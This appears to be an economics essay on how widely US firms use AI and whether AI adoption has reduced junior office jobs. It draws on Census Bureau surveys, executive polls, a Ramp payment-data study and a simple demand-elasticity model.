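| Who uses AI in the US | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, any business function, past two weeks (Census Bureau) | to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Firms with at least 250 employees (Census Bureau, average of six surveys) | to 4 October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work (Allen) | November 2025 | about 41% |
| Ramp's customers paying for AI (Benaich) | September 2026 | 55.9% |
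| Firms, according to their executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025 | 78% |

The Census Bureau's main figure counts a firm with two employees the same as one with fifty thousand. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighting last winter's results by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%. The executives answered a broader question, which included robots and older kinds of machine learning. Only 41% of firms across the four countries used language models to write text. Ramp's figure leaves out free tools, and Ramp's customers probably include more technology firms than average.

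The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails. Older figures are therefore not comparable with the new ones. In October 2026, because of a presidential order, the bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" in the question with "super intelligence", but the share of firms reporting AI use barely changed.

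Between the two changes of wording, the Census figure rose steadily from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than eleven months. Firms have predicted this growth well. Last winter they expected 22% of firms to be using AI within six months, and 21.8% were by late July. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) note, their plans for the first half of 2025 were also about right. So inertia in adoption is fairly predictable, at least when measured by whether a firm uses AI at all.

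The oldest Census figure cited in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) shows that only 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023. American office jobs had been declining since April 2023, so this is another reason to doubt that AI started the decline.

### Buying a licence and redesigning the work

Most firms that use AI don't use it much. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, with 28% not using it at all and only 7% using it for more than five hours. In the Census survey, 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and two-thirds use it only to help people with tasks. Of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71% have replaced only a small number.

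In the Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, chatbot users saved an average of 3% of their time, according to Fortune (2025), or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. If a bank's 100 analysts each saved that much, the total would equal three full-time jobs. But no single analyst would become redundant, and each would probably use the spare hour to double-check work or leave early. The researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. Their data come from the early years of ChatGPT, and better tools should save more time, but the savings would still be spread across many workers.

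To employ three fewer analysts, the bank has to redesign the work. It must decide which credit reports don't need an analyst, combine the remaining steps into fewer jobs, change its approval rules and make somebody responsible for what the AI produces. These changes cost money, can go wrong and need the help of managers who may not want a smaller department.

Factories took a long time to benefit from electricity for similar reasons. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) describes how manufacturers had arranged their factories around one large engine that drove every machine through belts. Electric motors made a different layout possible, but manufacturers who installed an electric engine and kept the belts missed most of the benefits. The largest gains came only after firms learned to reorganise production.

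Something similar may be happening with AI. Benaich reports that in a 2026 McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, but only 37% thought it had improved earnings at all.

The distinction also seems to matter for employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms were more likely to report AI-related job cuts if they used AI in more functions or had invested more in it. After allowing for these differences, it finds no significant link between cuts and how widely employees used AI for their own tasks. This suggests that employees' own use of AI threatens few jobs until the firm changes how it operates, as inertia would predict. However, only 2% of firms reported any AI-related cuts, and a firm that already wants to shrink has more reason to reorganise.

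### What managers report about employment

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok points out that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

These percentages are shares of firms, so a company that cut 5,000 jobs counts the same as a shop that cut one. Only about 10% of the businesses the bureau contacted responded. Managers may also not think of a vacancy they never opened as an effect of AI, although most of the missing junior jobs seem to have been lost that way.

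Yotzov and colleagues asked about a longer period and got a similar answer. More than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. The average effect was a 0.09% fall in employment in the US, a 0.14% fall in Britain, and a small rise in both Germany and Australia.

The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting that AI would reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7%, with larger falls in the US (1.2%) and Britain (1.4%). In early 2025, British executives had predicted a fall of only 0.8%. US employees, asked the same question about their own firms, expected a rise of 0.5%. The executives may know more, since their one-year employment forecasts have been fairly accurate, but forecasting the effects of a new technology over three years is much harder.

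Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that large companies expected AI to reduce jobs, while smaller ones expected modest gains. They also found that routine clerical jobs were becoming less important and skilled technical jobs more important.

Even a 1.4% fall could matter a lot to beginners. British executives who expected cuts said that about two-thirds of them would come from hiring fewer people. At a firm with 1,000 employees, that would mean about nine fewer recruits over three years. If the firm normally takes on 30 graduates a year and all nine missing recruits are graduates, its graduate hiring would fall by 10%.

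If inertia explains the gap, we should see little effect so far and more later. But people might also forecast bigger effects year after year for a technology that never lives up to its promise, so the forecasts are weak evidence until some of them come true.

### Do the heaviest users of AI hire the most?

Altman told CNBC that, among the companies he knew, those that had adopted AI most were also hiring most. A month later, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) published *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, which in effect tests this. They matched Ramp's payment records for 21,559 American firms with employment histories that the data firm Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

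Kharazian and colleagues then divided the adopters by how much they spent per employee in those first three months. The top third spent an average of $33.67 a month and the others $2.78. They compared each group with firms that hadn't yet adopted AI but later did so at a similar intensity. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at the heavy spenders was 10.2% higher than in the comparison group, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The light spenders showed no significant change in either.

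This supports Altman, but the heavy spenders were small firms. They averaged about 27 employees before adopting AI, ten of them in entry-level jobs, so the striking 12% rise in entry-level jobs amounts to roughly one extra junior per firm. The light spenders averaged 193 employees. Multiplying these averages by the number of firms in each group shows that the heavy spenders employed only about one in 18 of the people at adopting firms. The rest worked at firms where AI had made no detectable difference to headcount.

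Growth may also have led firms to buy AI, which economists call reverse causation. A start-up might raise $10 million in March, buy AI coding tools for its engineers in April, and hire ten more people over the summer. Its records would show AI spending followed by hiring, but the investors' money would have caused both. In the study, 34% of all adopters had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted AI. Before adopting AI, the typical heavy spender was already growing by 8.9% a year, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted it.

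Kharazian and colleagues knew this, which is why they used later adopters for comparison. That controls for lasting differences between firms that buy AI and firms that don't, but not for the possibility that firms tend to buy AI just as they are about to expand. In three of the eleven months they checked before adoption, headcount at the heavy spenders already differed significantly from that of the comparison group. Chance alone would usually produce at most one such month.

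The spending measure could add to the problem. It divides a firm's first three months of AI spending by its headcount before adoption, so a firm that hires quickly and buys subscriptions for its recruits looks like a heavier user than it is. This probably explains only a little of the result, because headcount was just 2% higher after three months and most of the growth came later.

Other studies of firms have had different results. The French comparison found no significant difference in employment between intensive users and the rest, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell by about 9% at American firms that had advertised for someone to build AI into their work. A firm that creates such a job is probably planning to reorganise, and junior employees might do badly there. They might do well at a start-up with 27 employees, which has little to reorganise and a lot still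 to build.

Altman's sample is narrower than any of these. He mostly hears from executives at OpenAI's customers, who have more reason to tell him about growth than about the graduates they didn't hire. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows how much this kind of selection can matter. Yin and Ogut estimated the relationship between AI exposure and employment since ChatGPT, changing only which AI platform's records they used. The size of the estimate varied by a factor of 1.9, and consumer and business users of the same company's AI gave results in opposite directions.

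### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

Altman also claimed that companies talking about AI layoffs generally use AI least, and that AI is "a convenient way to explain it". Ellison (2026), in *Heavy AI Adopters Grew Headcount 10%. The Rest Saw Nothing*, cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of 87,714 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first five months of 2026, or 22% of all announced cuts. Even if AI caused every one, and all were office jobs, they would come to less than 0.3% of the country's white-collar employment.

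The best-known case is Block, a payments company. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, used AI as a rationale for laying off 40% of the staff, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*.

Executives have an incentive to attribute job cuts to AI. Saying they hired too many people in 2021 admits a mistake, and blaming weak sales frightens investors, while saying AI has made the company more efficient sounds like good management. SIEPR reports that both industry leaders and labour economists are sceptical of the AI explanation. Some narrow cuts may reflect automation, but others seem to come from pandemic overhiring or from a wish to free up cash for investment in AI.

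A company that lays people off to pay for AI is telling the truth when it blames AI, even though the software may not be able to do their work. Such a company also isn't a light user of AI, so its layoffs contradict Altman's claim. The 120 job cuts that Commonwealth Bank, an OpenAI customer, attributed to AI in May also contradict it. In the Census data, firms that had built AI into more of their operations reported cuts more often.

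Nobody seems to have tested Altman's claim directly by comparing companies' layoff announcements with their spending on AI. Ramp's records could make this possible for some companies. Altman is probably right that many firms exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, but there is little evidence that these firms use AI the least.

### When cheaper work creates more work

Faber asked Altman whether the price of tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies charge for, was still falling. Altman said it was, but "not as fast as the desire to use those tokens" was rising. If demand for the work people do with AI also rises faster than its price falls, cheaper work could mean more jobs.

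Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose each unit of output again needs a share s of its old labour, and the price falls in the same proportion. Output is then s^(−e) times its old level, and employment compared with before is

N/N₀ = s × s^(−e) = s^(1 − e)

If a bank's credit reports need half as much labour and cost clients half as much, s is 0.5. The results below are for a bank that starts with 100 analysts.

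| Elasticity, e | Reports sold, compared with before | Analysts employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 71 |
| 1 | 200% | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141 |

When each report takes half the work, an elasticity of 1 means that sales double and the bank still needs all its analysts. At a lower elasticity, clients buy more reports, but not enough to keep all the analysts employed. At a higher elasticity, the bank has to hire more.

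The assumption that the price halves is generous. If analysts' pay is only half the cost of a report and the other costs stay the same, halving the labour reduces the cost by a quarter. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by only 54%, and the bank needs 77 analysts. For the bank to keep all 100, demand would need an elasticity of about 2.4. The AI also costs money, and the bank may keep part of the saving as profit, so the price could fall by even less.

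Demand may also be more elastic for one firm than for the whole market. If one consultancy halves its prices, it attracts clients from its rivals as well as people who couldn't afford a consultant before. It may hire while its rivals shrink. Once all the consultancies have halved their prices, none can use the lower price to take clients from the others. This could be part of why Kharazian and colleagues found heavy users of AI growing, so their 10% figure might not apply to an economy where everyone used AI heavily.

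*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) studies earlier kinds of AI between 2010 and 2023 and distinguishes similar effects. Demand for workers falls as AI becomes able to do more of their tasks on average. But AI can also make a firm more productive, and a more productive firm may need more labour overall.

Software is the most promising case for growing demand, because companies have long lists of programs they would like and can't afford. Suppose a bank wants a tool that would be worth $150,000 to it, but doesn't build it because it would take $200,000 of programmers' time. If AI halves the time, the tool costs $100,000 and the bank builds it. The elasticity of demand for programming depends on how many such projects used to cost slightly more than they were worth.

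The evidence on software jobs is mixed. The recent rise in advertisements for developers would fit an elasticity above 1, and so would the Ramp study, in which heavy AI users increased their engineering staff by about 7% and their entry-level engineers by almost as much. But French statisticians found that programming jobs in France and the US fell over two years while output rose, which would fit an elasticity between 0 and 1. An advertisement isn't a hire, and other things affected both figures, so neither gives a reliable estimate. Employers may also be advertising more now because the tools only became really good in late 2025, when the statisticians' two years were nearly over.

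Growing demand can't protect jobs by itself. If AI did every step of the credit report, the bank could sell a million of them without employing any analysts. More demand increases whatever work is left for people, so it only protects jobs if the models still have weak spots or clients still want a person. That makes it more an addition to Altman's reasons than an alternative to them. Inertia does compete with them, because it could explain why junior jobs have survived even if both of his reasons were wrong.

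### What to expect by 2029

The explanations differ on what would happen to junior office jobs if AI models stopped improving, or if firms finished putting today's models to use.

| Explanation | If models stopped improving | If firms fully adopted today's models |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Losses continue as firms catch up | The delayed losses arrive |
| Jagged capability | Jobs that depend on the weak spots are safe | Few further losses |
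| Preference for a person | Jobs with valued human contact are safe | The same jobs are still safe |
| Growing demand | Depends on how far prices still have to fall | Jobs grow where e is above 1 and shrink where it is below |

Models are improving while firms adopt them, which makes the explanations harder to separate, but productivity data may help. If firms have barely changed how they work, output per employee should hardly have moved, whereas if growing demand has saved the jobs, both output per employee and sales should have risen a lot. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported that AI had had no effect on productivity over the past three years. This suggests that most of the economy has had few productivity gains for demand to offset, and that slow or shallow use of AI explains more of the gap. Software is an exception, since programmers' output has clearly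 risen.

Jaggedness could also produce flat productivity if firms try AI and find that it doesn't save them time. To distinguish this from inertia, researchers would have to follow firms that have thoroughly redesigned their work. If those firms need far fewer juniors, the others have been slow to do the same, but if they rehire the juniors they cut, either the models weren't good enough or customers objected.

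Altman has set rough deadlines. In Sydney he said he would be more concerned if businesses were still asking about productivity gains a year later, in May 2027. He told CNBC that within "another year or two" companies would have a much better idea of what their AI spending was getting them. The executives' forecasts run until about the end of 2028. If the Census Bureau's measure keeps rising at this year's pace, a little over 40% of American firms will be using AI by then, and inertia will be a weak explanation for why those that have used it for years don't need fewer people.
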